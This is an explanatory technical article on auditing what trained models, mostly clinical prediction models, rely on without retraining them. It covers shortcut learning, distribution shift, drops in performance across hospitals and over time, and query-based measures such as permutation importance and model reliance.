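# Auditing what a deployed model relies on without retraining it

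## What it means to audit a finished model

A machine learning model learns from past examples to predict an outcome, and people then use it on new cases, often in other places and in later years. Some of the patterns it learned may hold only in those examples. In a post-hoc audit, the auditor examines the model after training has ended, without changing its parameters (the numbers that training adjusted). A reliance audit is a post-hoc audit done to find out which properties of the input the model's predictions depend on, and which of those are likely to cause errors in other settings.

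*From Training to Deployment* (Vlontzos, Papanastasiou and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital model that predicts which discharged patients will soon be readmitted. At weekends, the hospital's triage staff admit mostly sicker patients, who return more often. Weekend admission therefore correlates with readmission in the hospital's records, and the model learns to use the day of admission. In the paper's figures, which are illustrative rather than measured, the model is 88% accurate on its own hospital's data and 62% accurate at a partner hospital.

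Nothing went wrong in training in this example. The link between day and readmission was real and stable, and it improved the predictions. Testing the model on other patients from the same hospital would only have confirmed the link, because the hospital had sorted those patients under the same triage policy.

### The basic terms

A feature is any property of the input that a model could use, such as a column in a table, a visible mark on an image or a pattern in text. A model relies on a feature if its predictions change when someone changes the feature or how it is associated with the outcome. The simplest check is to replace "Saturday" with "Tuesday" in one patient's record, change nothing else and run the model again. If the predicted risk changes, the model relies on the day, at least for that patient.

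A model's scores can correlate with a feature the model doesn't rely on. Suppose the readmission model receives blood tests but not the day of the week. Its scores will still be higher at weekends, because weekend patients are sicker and their blood tests show it. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) tests for this problem with two features. One matched the label perfectly in training. The other had a correlation of −0.8 with the positive label in training and about +0.6 in the test data. A model trained this way should ignore the second feature or count it as evidence for a negative case, yet in the test data that feature can still accompany high scores. An auditor who looks only at which features accompany high scores may therefore get even the direction of the reliance wrong.

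A causal feature, such as severity of illness, helps bring about the outcome, so we have reason to expect its link to the outcome to hold in other places. A spurious feature, such as the day of admission, predicts the outcome in the training data only because of how those data arose. A spurious feature that a trained model relies on is called a shortcut. An environment is a source of data with its own conditions, such as a particular hospital, device, population or period.

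In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) define shortcuts as decision rules that do well on data resembling the training data and fail on data that differ systematically. Their example is a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network easily classified new pictures with the same layout, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes around, because it had learned the positions. At least three rules fit the original pictures (shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller), and testing on similar pictures could not have shown which one the network had learned.

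### What can differ between two hospitals

Let X stand for everything the hospital records about a patient at admission and Y for whether the patient comes back. The distribution of the data splits into two factors:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X)$$

The joint distribution has two factors, the mix of patients and the chance of readmission for a patient with a given record. Any difference in the joint distribution between training and use is a distribution shift.

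In a covariate shift, the mix of patients changes but the chance that a patient with a given record returns stays the same. For example, the partner hospital may admit more people over 80, while an 80-year-old with a given record is as likely to return there as at the original hospital. In a concept shift, that chance changes. If the partner's nurses telephone every patient in the week after discharge, fewer patients with the same record will come back. *Multi-Modal FHIR Sensor Fusion for Real-Time Clinical Decision Support* describes a similar case in cardiac care, where a site that intervenes earlier sees fewer patients deteriorate from the same physiological state.

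The frequency of the outcome, P(Y), can also change. It follows from the other two ingredients, but one version of this change deserves separate treatment because the correction is so simple. Suppose 10% of patients are readmitted at the home hospital and 20% at the partner, and the records of readmitted patients have the same distribution at both hospitals, as do the records of patients who are not readmitted. Every patient's odds of readmission are then 2.25 times as high at the partner as at home (0.20/0.80 divided by 0.10/0.90), so a predicted risk of 20% should become 36%. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* explains that this correction is just Bayes' rule and needs no new model. Strictly speaking, this is also a concept shift, because the chance of readmission for a given record has changed.

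The day of admission doesn't fit neatly into any of these types, because the type of shift depends partly on what the record includes. Suppose that at both hospitals, half of severely ill patients return and a tenth of the others do. At the home hospital, 60% of weekend admissions and 20% of weekday admissions are severe, so the readmission rate is 34% for weekend patients and 18% for weekday patients. The partner hospital's triage is the same all week, with 20% of admissions severe, so 18% of its patients return whatever the day. If the record leaves out severity, this is a concept shift, because weekend patients with the same record have a 34% chance of returning at the home hospital and an 18% chance at the partner. If severity is included, patients with the same record have the same chance of returning at both hospitals. Only the mix of patients differs, which makes it a covariate shift.

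With admissions spread evenly over the week, the overall readmission rate in this example also drops, from about 23% to 18%, and any blood test that tracks severity will have a different distribution at the partner. Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025), in *When Shift Happens*, treat such simultaneous changes as the normal case. When an unrecorded variable influences both the inputs and the outcome, a change in it can shift the inputs, the outcome frequency and the relation between them all at once. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, drop the usual requirement that P(Y|X) stay fixed in a covariate shift. In their work with sleep measurements, they picked people from the general population who matched sleep-clinic patients on every measured characteristic. Prediction still did not work equally well in the two groups,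 because nobody had measured everything that leads a doctor to refer a patient to a sleep clinic.

### Four questions about one feature

People who worry about a shortcut often run together four questions:

1. Decodability: can a separate classifier read the feature from the model's internal representation?
2. Reliance: do the model's predictions depend on it?
3. Spuriousness: does the feature predict the outcome only because of how the training data arose?
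4. Harm: will the reliance make the model worse at the new site?

The answers can differ in almost any combination. Suppose the readmission model is a neural network, which turns each record into a long list of intermediate numbers before it produces a risk. A classifier fitted to those numbers may recover the day of admission perfectly, which shows that they contain that information. But the network's final step may give it no weight, in which case changing Saturday to Tuesday doesn't change the predicted risk.

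A model also doesn't necessarily rely more on information that is easier to decode from it. In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) compared two models that turn electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) into such lists of numbers. Among patients with the same diagnosis status, a classifier could identify the recording device with an AUROC of 0.96 from the first model and 0.90 from the second. (AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores above a random negative one; 0.5 is chance.) But in a test of behaviour, diagnoses based on the second model were more than twice as vulnerable to a change in the link between device and disease, so ranking the models by decodability would have put them in the wrong order.

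Experiments on the model alone cannot show whether the day of admission is a spurious feature, because that depends on the hospital. If weekend staffing is thin and patients admitted on a Saturday get worse care, the day helps cause readmission and is a causal feature. The model's parameters and its response to the Saturday–Tuesday swap would be the same in either case.

Researchers seldom decide whether a correlation is spurious by working out causes. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found very few that used a formal causal definition. Researchers objected to a correlation on one of four other grounds: it was irrelevant to the task, it did not generalise, a human would not have used it, or it did social or ethical harm. The day of admission is spurious on the first two grounds, because it has no medical content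 and its meaning changes with the triage policy. But it is perhaps not spurious on the third, because a doctor who knew the policy might well take a Saturday admission as a sign of serious illness. Bell and Wang also point out that a technically spurious link can be stable and useful. The moon's phase governs both the tides and the brightness of the night, so night-time light predicts changes in the tide fairly well without causing them.

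The evidence gives less support to the idea that relying on spurious features is harmful. If the partner hospital uses the same weekend triage, the day of the week is a decent proxy for unrecorded severity there too, and a model without it would do worse. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt tested the general claim on 16 prediction tasks, including hospital readmission. For each task, they trained some models only on features with a clear causal influence on the outcome and others on all available features. The models with all the features were more accurate in new domains in every task. In *When Shifts Happen*, a set of slides on their confounding work, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues report that XGBoost, a common method that combines many decision trees, was 77.0% accurate in new domains with all features and 69.9% accurate with only the causal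 ones.

Part of that gap is probably due to how few features the causal lists contained. For readmission, Nastl and Hardt counted only 5 of 46 features as clearly causal, and in 7 of the 16 tasks the causal models often did little beyond predicting the more common outcome. Their simulations also indicate that causal features perform better once the shift is strong enough. So the result does not show that the readmission model is safe, because its shortcut fails outright at a hospital with different triage. It does mean that reliance on a spurious feature is not enough to establish harm, and an auditor also has to check how the feature behaves at the particular site.

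### Audit, validation and monitoring

Hospitals already have two established ways of checking a model, and neither is a reliance audit.

In external validation, researchers run the model on data collected separately from the development data, at other sites (geographic validation) or at a later time (temporal validation). As Wan, Caffo and Vedula describe it, they then measure discrimination, meaning how well the model separates patients who have the outcome from those who do not, and calibration, meaning whether 40 in a hundred patients with a predicted risk of 40% have the outcome. The 62% at the partner hospital is one such result. It shows that the model does badly there but not why. The reason could be the day of admission, an older population or a different way of coding diagnoses. A good score can also mislead, because at a partner with the same weekend triage the model might score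 88% again while still relying on the day of admission, and then do worse if the triage policy changed.

Monitoring means watching a model in use for signs that something has changed. Many monitoring systems watch the model's inputs or outputs because outcomes arrive late. For example, nobody knows at discharge which patients will return within a month. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals, with a model that predicts death in hospital. Without using outcomes from the new data, the detector found a change in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP and D-dimer. It detected no shift when two hospitals moved to a more sensitive troponin test. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, calls for monitoring even after strong external validation,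 because guidelines, coding systems and devices keep changing.

But detecting a shift does not show how it affects the model, as Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026) point out in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*. The partner's share of weekend admissions might double without affecting a model that ignores the day of the week. One has to know what the model relies on to tell an alarming shift from an irrelevant one. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration did a version of this by comparing the size of each input's shift with the weight the original algorithm gave that input.

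### Why auditors leave the model as it is

Much of the research on spurious features concerns training. Invariant risk minimisation, for example, changes the training objective so that the model favours relations that hold in every environment. This doesn't help someone who already has a model and wants to know what it learned.

Auditors often cannot retrain the model. A hospital that licenses a model from a vendor may only have the right to send it records and receive predictions. The training data may be closed to outsiders, or the original hospital may have deleted them. If a regulator approved a fixed version, changing the parameters can require new approval. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) also describes a statistical obstacle, which is that a flexible model trained from scratch on only a few labelled cases from the new site may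 fit the noise in them. The paper instead uses a separate audit model solely to estimate when the old model is correct.

Even an auditor with the data and permission to retrain would face a more basic problem, because retraining produces a different model. Bell and Wang note that infinitely many functions fit any given training set perfectly, and developers have limited control over which one training finds. A retrained readmission model might rely on the day more than the old one did, or less. To learn why last year's model rated certain patients as safe to send home, the hospital has to examine that model.

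Auditing a model without retraining it means leaving its parameters unchanged. The auditor can query the model by feeding it altered records and comparing the outputs. The Normalised Sensitivity Ratio, which Vlontzos and colleagues propose for comparing a model's sensitivity to a feature across sites, requires only queries and a sample of data from each site. An auditor with access to the inside of the model can also read its activations (the intermediate numbers it computes for each record), or alter them temporarily during a run and see whether the prediction changes. The auditor can also fit a small separate probe to the activations, because the probe has its own parameters and fitting it doesn't change the model's. Fine-tuning the model on the partner's patients counts as retraining, and so does refitting only its last layer.

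One borderline case is common with large pretrained models. Mussabayeva and colleagues froze the encoder, the part of an ECG model that turns a recording into numbers. They then fitted their own heads, which perform the final diagnostic step, and froze those too before testing. In one sense they retrained nothing, because the encoder never changed. But their findings about reliance apply to the encoder together with those heads, so a hospital that runs the same encoder with its own head would have to test that head.

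## How models change in performance across sites, populations and periods

The readmission model's fall from 88% to 62% accuracy is an invented example, but researchers have measured real drops in performance between hospitals, between patient groups and over time. These measurements are the main reason people worry about shortcuts. Most of them show only how well a model performed and don't show what it relied on.

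### Sites

The best-known case is a pneumonia detector from 2018. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three institutions: the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of Indiana hospitals. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both. They held back a fifth of the patients at those two institutions for testing, and kept all the Indiana images as an external test. The AUROCs were:

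| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The pneumonia network that Zech and colleagues trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUROC of 0.931 on the combined test set, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. On each hospital's images taken separately, it did about as well as the network trained at that hospital alone. Its advantage came from comparisons across hospitals. In the study, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as showing pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. AUROC measures how often a model scores a positive image above a negative one, and about 73% of the possible pairs in the combined test set match a positive image from Mount Sinai with a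 negative one from the NIH. A model can rank all of those pairs correctly by giving every Mount Sinai image a higher score, without using any information about the lungs. Zech and colleagues tested a rule based only on which hospital an image came from, and it reached an AUROC of 0.861.

A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of the Mount Sinai ones. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but the network could identify the hospital without it. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

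That is evidence only that the information can be decoded. To find out whether a pneumonia detector would use it, Zech and colleagues assembled five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. With 5% pneumonia at both hospitals, the trained network scored 0.739 on new patients from the same hospitals and 0.732 on patients in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the scores were 0.899 and 0.641. With the imbalance reversed, they were 0.849 and 0.683. This is strong evidence that networks trained this way use information about the hospital when it helps. But the experiment required training five new networks, so it doesn't help someone who has to judge one finished model.

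The size of a model's drop in performance is a poor guide to which model is best. Of the three networks, the one trained on both hospitals had the largest drop in Indiana but still scored highest there. The Indiana data contained only 39 pneumonia images, so even that ranking is uncertain. The small number of images may also explain why the two networks trained at a single hospital showed no statistically significant drop.

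Two years later, several groups built COVID-19 detectors by taking X-rays of infected patients from one source and X-rays of uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, did the same, combining 408 positive images from scientific publications and websites with the NIH images as negatives. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore separated infected from uninfected patients perfectly. The networks did very well on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Valencia images also performed worse when tested on the first dataset, even though their positive and negative cases came from one region.

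DeGrave and colleagues considered more innocent explanations for the drop. Simpler models might have learned fewer quirks of the data, but their performance dropped as well. The meaning of the label might also have changed, since an infected person's X-ray can look normal. But the drop remained when the researchers counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19. They then swapped the laterality markers (the letters that show left and right) between a positive and a negative image. Each prediction shifted toward the label of the image the new marker came from, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. This showed that the networks relied on the markers, which the drop in Valencia alone could not show.

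Researchers built all of those networks for study, but for a commercial product in wide use, the best evidence concerns the Epic Sepsis Model. The health-records company Epic supplies it to hospitals that use its software, and it scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Version 1, from 2018, is a logistic regression with fixed coefficients, for which Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. In *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) pooled independent evaluations covering 922,754 patients and found an AUROC of 0.65. Within one group of nine hospitals, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72.

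Other Epic tools also performed worse than the company reported. The pooled AUROC was 0.70 for the readmission model, against Epic's 0.73, and 0.76 for the model that predicts death, against 0.89. The index that predicts deterioration on the ward nearly matched Epic's figure, at 0.79 against 0.80. For every tool, Patel and colleagues attributed at least 93% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. With samples this large, the percentage can be that high even when the differences between hospitals are modest.

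Version 2 of the sepsis model, from 2022, combines many decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed it in live use through 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems. Version 2 beat version 1 at all four, but its performance varied a good deal:

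| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Encounters with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts to check per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

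The share of flagged patients who go on to have the condition is the positive predictive value (PPV). It depends on how common the condition is as well as on the model:

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence}}{\text{sensitivity} \times \text{prevalence} + (1-\text{specificity}) \times (1-\text{prevalence})}$$

Sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases the model flags, is 60% at every site here. Specificity is the share of patients without sepsis that it doesn't flag. MetroHealth had a higher specificity than Oregon (96% against 88%), but sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth, so an alert there was less likely to be correct. A hospital also can't simply use another's threshold. A threshold of 14 catches 60% of cases in Michigan, but it would set off far more alerts at Emory than the threshold of 37 that catches 60% there.

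The range from 0.82 to 0.92 could arise without the model relying on a shortcut, such as quirks of some hospitals. All four health systems trained version 2 on their own past patients before they switched it on, so the table compares four models with different parameters. Wong and colleagues suggest other reasons for the differences. Sepsis that patients already have when they reach the emergency department is easier to predict than sepsis that develops on a ward, and Emory and MetroHealth had more cases of the first kind. The analysis also left out sepsis cases that began in the first hour without a blood count, because Epic considers those early scores unreliable. This removed 30% of the sepsis cases in Michigan and 10% at Emory.

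The way evaluators define and count sepsis cases can affect a model's measured performance as much as the choice of hospital. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained version 2 of the model at Mass General Brigham, a Boston health system. With the same patients and scores, the AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94 depending on which of three standard sepsis definitions the study used. That 0.09 range is nearly as large as the difference between Michigan and MetroHealth.

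In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) tested version 2, without any local training, on 31,951 hospital stays at Tufts Medicine, also in the Boston area. They first evaluated one score per stay, using the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began for patients who developed it and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. This gave an AUROC of 0.86 and six false alerts for every true one. When they instead checked hour by hour whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a high score, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and there were 24 false alerts for every true one.

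Dutta and colleagues got 0.84 when they judged individual predictions over the same eight hours. Local training may account for some of that gap, and so may the timing of sepsis within a stay. At Tufts, 72% of sepsis cases began within 12 hours of admission, so a score that runs higher early in a stay will do well in any analysis that mixes early and late hours. Tuttle and colleagues removed that advantage, which can be large, by computing the AUROC separately for each hour and averaging the results. In public intensive-care data, Hendel (2026), in *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs*, predicted sepsis within 12 hours with an AUROC of 0.761 using only the hour of the stay and how often staff had taken each measurement. Adding the measured values raised this only to 0.779.

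### Populations

A model can also score differently at two hospitals only because they treat different people. At Mass General Brigham, the sepsis model's AUROC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. About two thirds of all encounters were emergency visits that ended with the patient going home, and very few of those patients had sepsis. The overall figure therefore comes largely from comparing seriously ill people with people well enough to leave, and those comparisons are easy to get right. The same model would have a lower AUROC at a hospital that sends fewer people home, even if it worked as well for each kind of patient.

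Age has a similar effect. At Tufts, the AUROC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.75 for those over 69. Among patients without sepsis, the model flagged fewer than 1% of the younger group and about a third of the older group at the suggested alert threshold. The performance of Epic's readmission model varied more. It scored between 0.72 and 0.76 at three hospitals of the Duke system in North Carolina, but 0.51, or about chance, among 467 Duke patients receiving intravenous antibiotics outside the hospital. This drop can also be explained without a shortcut, because a model that separates frail patients from robust ones will have trouble ranking patients who almost all have the same kind of serious infection.

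Neural networks can infer race and sex from a chest X-ray, so they might use these attributes as a stand-in for disease. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined this in radiology, dermatology and ophthalmology, with chest X-rays from six datasets around the world. They measured how strongly models encoded demographic attributes and how unequal the models' errors were between groups, both on data like the training data and at new sites. They concluded that the models did use demographic shortcuts. Correcting for those shortcuts during training closed the gaps between groups on the original data, but the benefit often did not carry over to new sites. The models that were fairest at new sites tended to be those that encoded less demographic information.

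This tendency is useful for choosing among many candidate models, but it has exceptions, such as Mussabayeva and colleagues' two ECG models, and it doesn't establish what any particular model does.

The 2025 study *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a newer kind of model, a large one that learns from images and text together and can look for many diseases. In five public chest X-ray datasets from several countries, the model missed disease more often in women, younger patients and Black patients, and Black women were among the groups affected. The gaps between groups were larger than when board-certified radiologists read the images. Patients' race could also be predicted from the model's internal representation far more accurately than radiologists could judge it.

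The gaps recurred in five datasets, so one hospital's peculiarities are unlikely to have caused them. But the study's findings that the model encodes race and underdiagnoses Black patients don't by themselves show that it underdiagnoses them because it encodes race. The original radiologists may have labelled disease less consistently in some groups, or the groups may have come to hospital at different stages of illness. To separate these possibilities, an auditor would have to change the information about race available to the model while keeping the signs of disease the same.

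### Periods

A model's performance can also decline at the site where it was validated. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four clinical AI systems at one large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months after deployment. The performance of all four declined, although nobody changed their parameters, inputs or alert thresholds. System A, which predicts transfer to intensive care, had an AUROC of 0.82 at validation, 0.81 in its first six months of use and 0.78 after that.

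System A's calibration worsened before its AUROC did. The calibration slope compares differences in predicted risk with differences in actual risk. It is 1 when they match and below 1 when the predictions are too extreme. System A's slope was 1.01 at validation, 0.88 in the first six months and 0.71 later. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have noticed almost no change in those first six months, even though the predicted risks that decide who gets extra attention were already wrong. The sepsis system and the outpatient diagnostic system showed the same pattern. In the fourth system, which predicts outcomes from scans, the AUROC fell more sharply, from 0.86 to 0.79, and the slope fell less, from 1.03 to 0.89.

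Kopanitsa then looked for what had changed alongside calibration. For System A, missing inputs had the strongest association with a falling slope (a standardised coefficient of −0.42), and shifts in patient demographics had almost none (−0.05). The missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, pending laboratory results and notes that staff hadn't finished. This fits the idea that changes in hospital routine harm calibration more than changes in the patients do, but it is an association in four systems at one organisation. Staff also acted on these predictions, which complicates the evaluation of any model in live use. If a warning leads to treatment that keeps a patient out of intensive care, the warning will look like an overestimate in the data.

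Language models have a version of the same problem, because people always use them on text written after the training data. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, measured how much this matters with small models of 411 million parameters. They trained a separate model on each year's web text, from collections that cover 2013 to 2025, and tested it on every other year. Text from some years is harder to predict than text from others, so they compared each model with one trained on the test year itself:

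$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

Here L(s,t) is the loss, a measure of how badly a model trained on text from year s predicts text from year t. The excess loss ΔL grew smoothly with the number of years between s and t. It was also larger when the training year came first, as it always does in deployment. For example, a model trained on 2015 text and tested on 2020 text would typically have a larger excess loss than one trained on 2020 text and tested on 2015 text.

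Some of the change in web text came from how the data were collected rather than from how people write. The sharpest yearly shift in the mix of topics came in 2017, when Common Crawl, the archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage and the number of websites in the data doubled or tripled.

Newer test data don't always lower a model's score. Thomas and colleagues also ran two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on dated benchmarks. On more recent material, both got worse at matching scientific citations and better at answering questions about the news. But across 19 open models and 12 datasets, older test results were less useful for predicting later performance. The latest year's score predicted the next year's about a third more accurately than the average of all earlier years did.

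How soon a test result becomes outdated depends on the data, and this can be estimated before training any predictive model. Hendel's method takes two records from the same unit (a patient, a loan or a disk drive) and uses a classifier to predict which came first. If nothing in the records changes over time, the classifier will do no better than chance, an AUROC of 0.5. For the daily health records of 360,106 disk drives, the AUROC was 0.525 when the two records were 7 to 29 days apart, 0.598 at 30 to 90 days and 0.734 at 90 to 180 days. A failure-prediction model that passes a test on data from the month after training has therefore been tested on data that had barely changed. Hendel recommends testing on data as far past the training period as the model will be in use.

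These figures describe the records, not any model's performance. Part of the change is due to ageing, because the records include counters such as a drive's hours of operation. Without those counters, the figure at 30 to 90 days drops from 0.598 to 0.527. A model that ignores them may barely be affected by the passing months.

### What a change in score leaves open

A fall in performance doesn't show which feature caused it. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia network only on Mount Sinai images, and it scored 0.802 there and 0.717 on NIH images. With training images from only one hospital, it can't have learned to tell hospitals apart, but it may have learned to tell Mount Sinai's departments apart. The wards and emergency department used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network could separate their images perfectly. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% of portable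 scans, against 32.8% in the emergency department). The network could therefore have used the department as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia, which would be of little use on NIH images.

But the labels differed too. At Mount Sinai, an image counted as positive if the radiologist mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, while the NIH labels were stricter. Most Mount Sinai images also came from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. Their pneumonia may have been more advanced and easier to see. Any of these differences could produce the drop from 0.802 to 0.717, and only the first involves a shortcut. Methods that divide a drop in performance among its possible causes can help narrow them down, but they need more information than two scores.

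A model can also keep a stable score while relying on shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays had passed through the body from front or back, about as well in the external images as in the original ones. The positioning of patients also differed between infected and uninfected people in both datasets. A COVID-19 detector that relied on such cues would keep part of its score in Valencia without learning anything about the disease. For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues attributed only a minority of their networks' performance to real signs of COVID-19, even though half of it remained on the external images.

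Some shortcuts could work at nearly every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so X-rays of collapsed lungs often show one, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube, which is easier than detecting the collapse. External validation on ordinary hospital archives would not expose this, because tubes accompany collapsed lungs there too. The network would fail in an emergency department, on patients who don't have a tube yet because nobody has diagnosed them.

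## Measuring reliance through queries alone

An auditor who can query a model isn't limited to the cases in hospital archives, and can make up inputs in which the chest tube and the collapsed lung come apart. With a table of patient records this is easy, because it takes only a swap of one value, like the change from Saturday to Tuesday in the readmission example. (Images and text are harder to edit one feature at a time and need methods of their own.)

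To measure reliance across a hospital, the auditor repeats the swap for many patients, taking the replacement values from real records. The auditor can record how far the predictions move, which is possible before anyone knows who will return, or how much the error grows, which requires outcomes. These two measures can disagree. For example, if a feature pushes predictions up for some patients and down for others without making them more accurate, swapping its values will move the predictions a lot but barely change the average error.

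### Permutation importance and model reliance

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the best-known version in 2001 for random forests, which are models that average many decision trees. The auditor shuffles one column of the table, so that each patient gets some other patient's day of admission, and measures the error again. The table has as many Saturdays as before, but they no longer go with severe illness or with readmission. The permutation importance of feature j is the average increase in error:

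$$I_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big) - L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)\right]$$

Here f is the model, L measures how wrong a prediction is, x_i is the record of patient i, and x_i with the superscript π,j is the same record with the shuffled value of feature j.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turn this into a ratio that they call model reliance. Take two random patients, a and b. Patient b keeps their own outcome and all their other features but receives patient a's value of feature j. The model's expected error on such mixed records, divided by its ordinary error, is its reliance on the feature:

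$$\text{MR}_j(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}, \qquad e_{\text{switch}}(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[L\big(Y^{(b)},\, f(X_j^{(a)}, X_{-j}^{(b)})\big)\right]$$

A ratio of 1 means that scrambling the feature does not change the error, and a ratio of 2 means that scrambling doubles it. The ratio falls below 1 when the model treats a feature as a sign of higher risk but it is really a sign of lower risk, because random values then cause less error than the true ones. A well-fitted model will rarely have a ratio below 1 on its own training data. At a new hospital, such a ratio would suggest that the model relies on a shortcut whose link to the outcome has reversed.

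Breiman's method uses one random shuffle, so its result varies a little from run to run. Fisher and colleagues average over every possible pair of patients, which removes that variation but not the uncertainty from a limited sample of patients.

### Two models that agree in training

Suppose the outcome equals x1, the severity of a patient's illness. The home hospital also gives each patient a triage code, x2, which nearly equals x1. Both features have mean 0 and variance 1. Model A predicts x1. Model B predicts 0.5x1 + 0.5x2. The two models make nearly identical, almost perfect predictions on the home hospital's data, so accuracy tests on that data cannot distinguish them.

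Shuffling x2 gives the two models different errors. Model A never uses x2, so its mean squared error stays at 0. Model B's prediction becomes 0.5x1 + 0.5x2′, where x2′ is some other patient's code, so its error is 0.5(x2′ − x1). Since x2′ and x1 are unrelated, its mean squared error is 0.25 × (1 + 1) = 0.5.

At a partner hospital where the triage code is unrelated to severity, the same calculation again gives errors of 0 for A and 0.5 for B, so the auditor can predict B's failure without any data from the partner.

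The prediction was exact because shuffling happens to reproduce the partner's conditions. If the correlation between code and severity at a new site is ρ, and the means and variances stay the same, B's error there is (1 − ρ)/2. At a site that numbers its codes in the opposite direction (ρ = −1), B's error would be 1, twice its error under shuffling. Permutation importance therefore measures how much the error rises when a correlation is lost completely, which is less than it rises when the correlation is reversed.

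The ratio form of model reliance is not useful here. A's original error is 0, so its ratio is undefined, and B's original error is close to 0, so its ratio is very large. Fisher and colleagues also define model reliance as the difference between the two errors, which gives sensible values of 0 for A and 0.5 for B.

Another common way to measure importance is to drop a feature, train a new model without it and see how much accuracy falls. That would have given the triage code an importance of about 0, since a model trained on severity alone predicts perfectly. The result would have been the same whether the hospital was using A or B. As Fisher and colleagues point out, the procedure compares two models and doesn't measure how much either one relies on the feature. *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) shows a related problem in a simulation where two features had a correlation of 0.8. Leave-one-out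 scores fell even for the feature that drove the outcome.

Because equally good models can rely on different features, Fisher and colleagues also calculate the lowest and highest reliance among all the good models of a given type. In the hospital example, the increase in error from shuffling the triage code ranges from 0 for model A to 2 for a model that predicts from the code alone. Such a range can help when nobody outside the vendor can query a model. Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary tool for predicting reoffending, by studying models that closely reproduced its scores. They concluded that race, sex and possible stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors. This evidence is much weaker than querying COMPAS would give, because the method assumes that at least one of the models studied relies on those features as much as COMPAS does.

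### SHAP values

Permutation importance is an average over many patients. To explain a single prediction, auditors often use SHAP values. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) based these values on a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP treats the features as the players and the prediction as the winnings.

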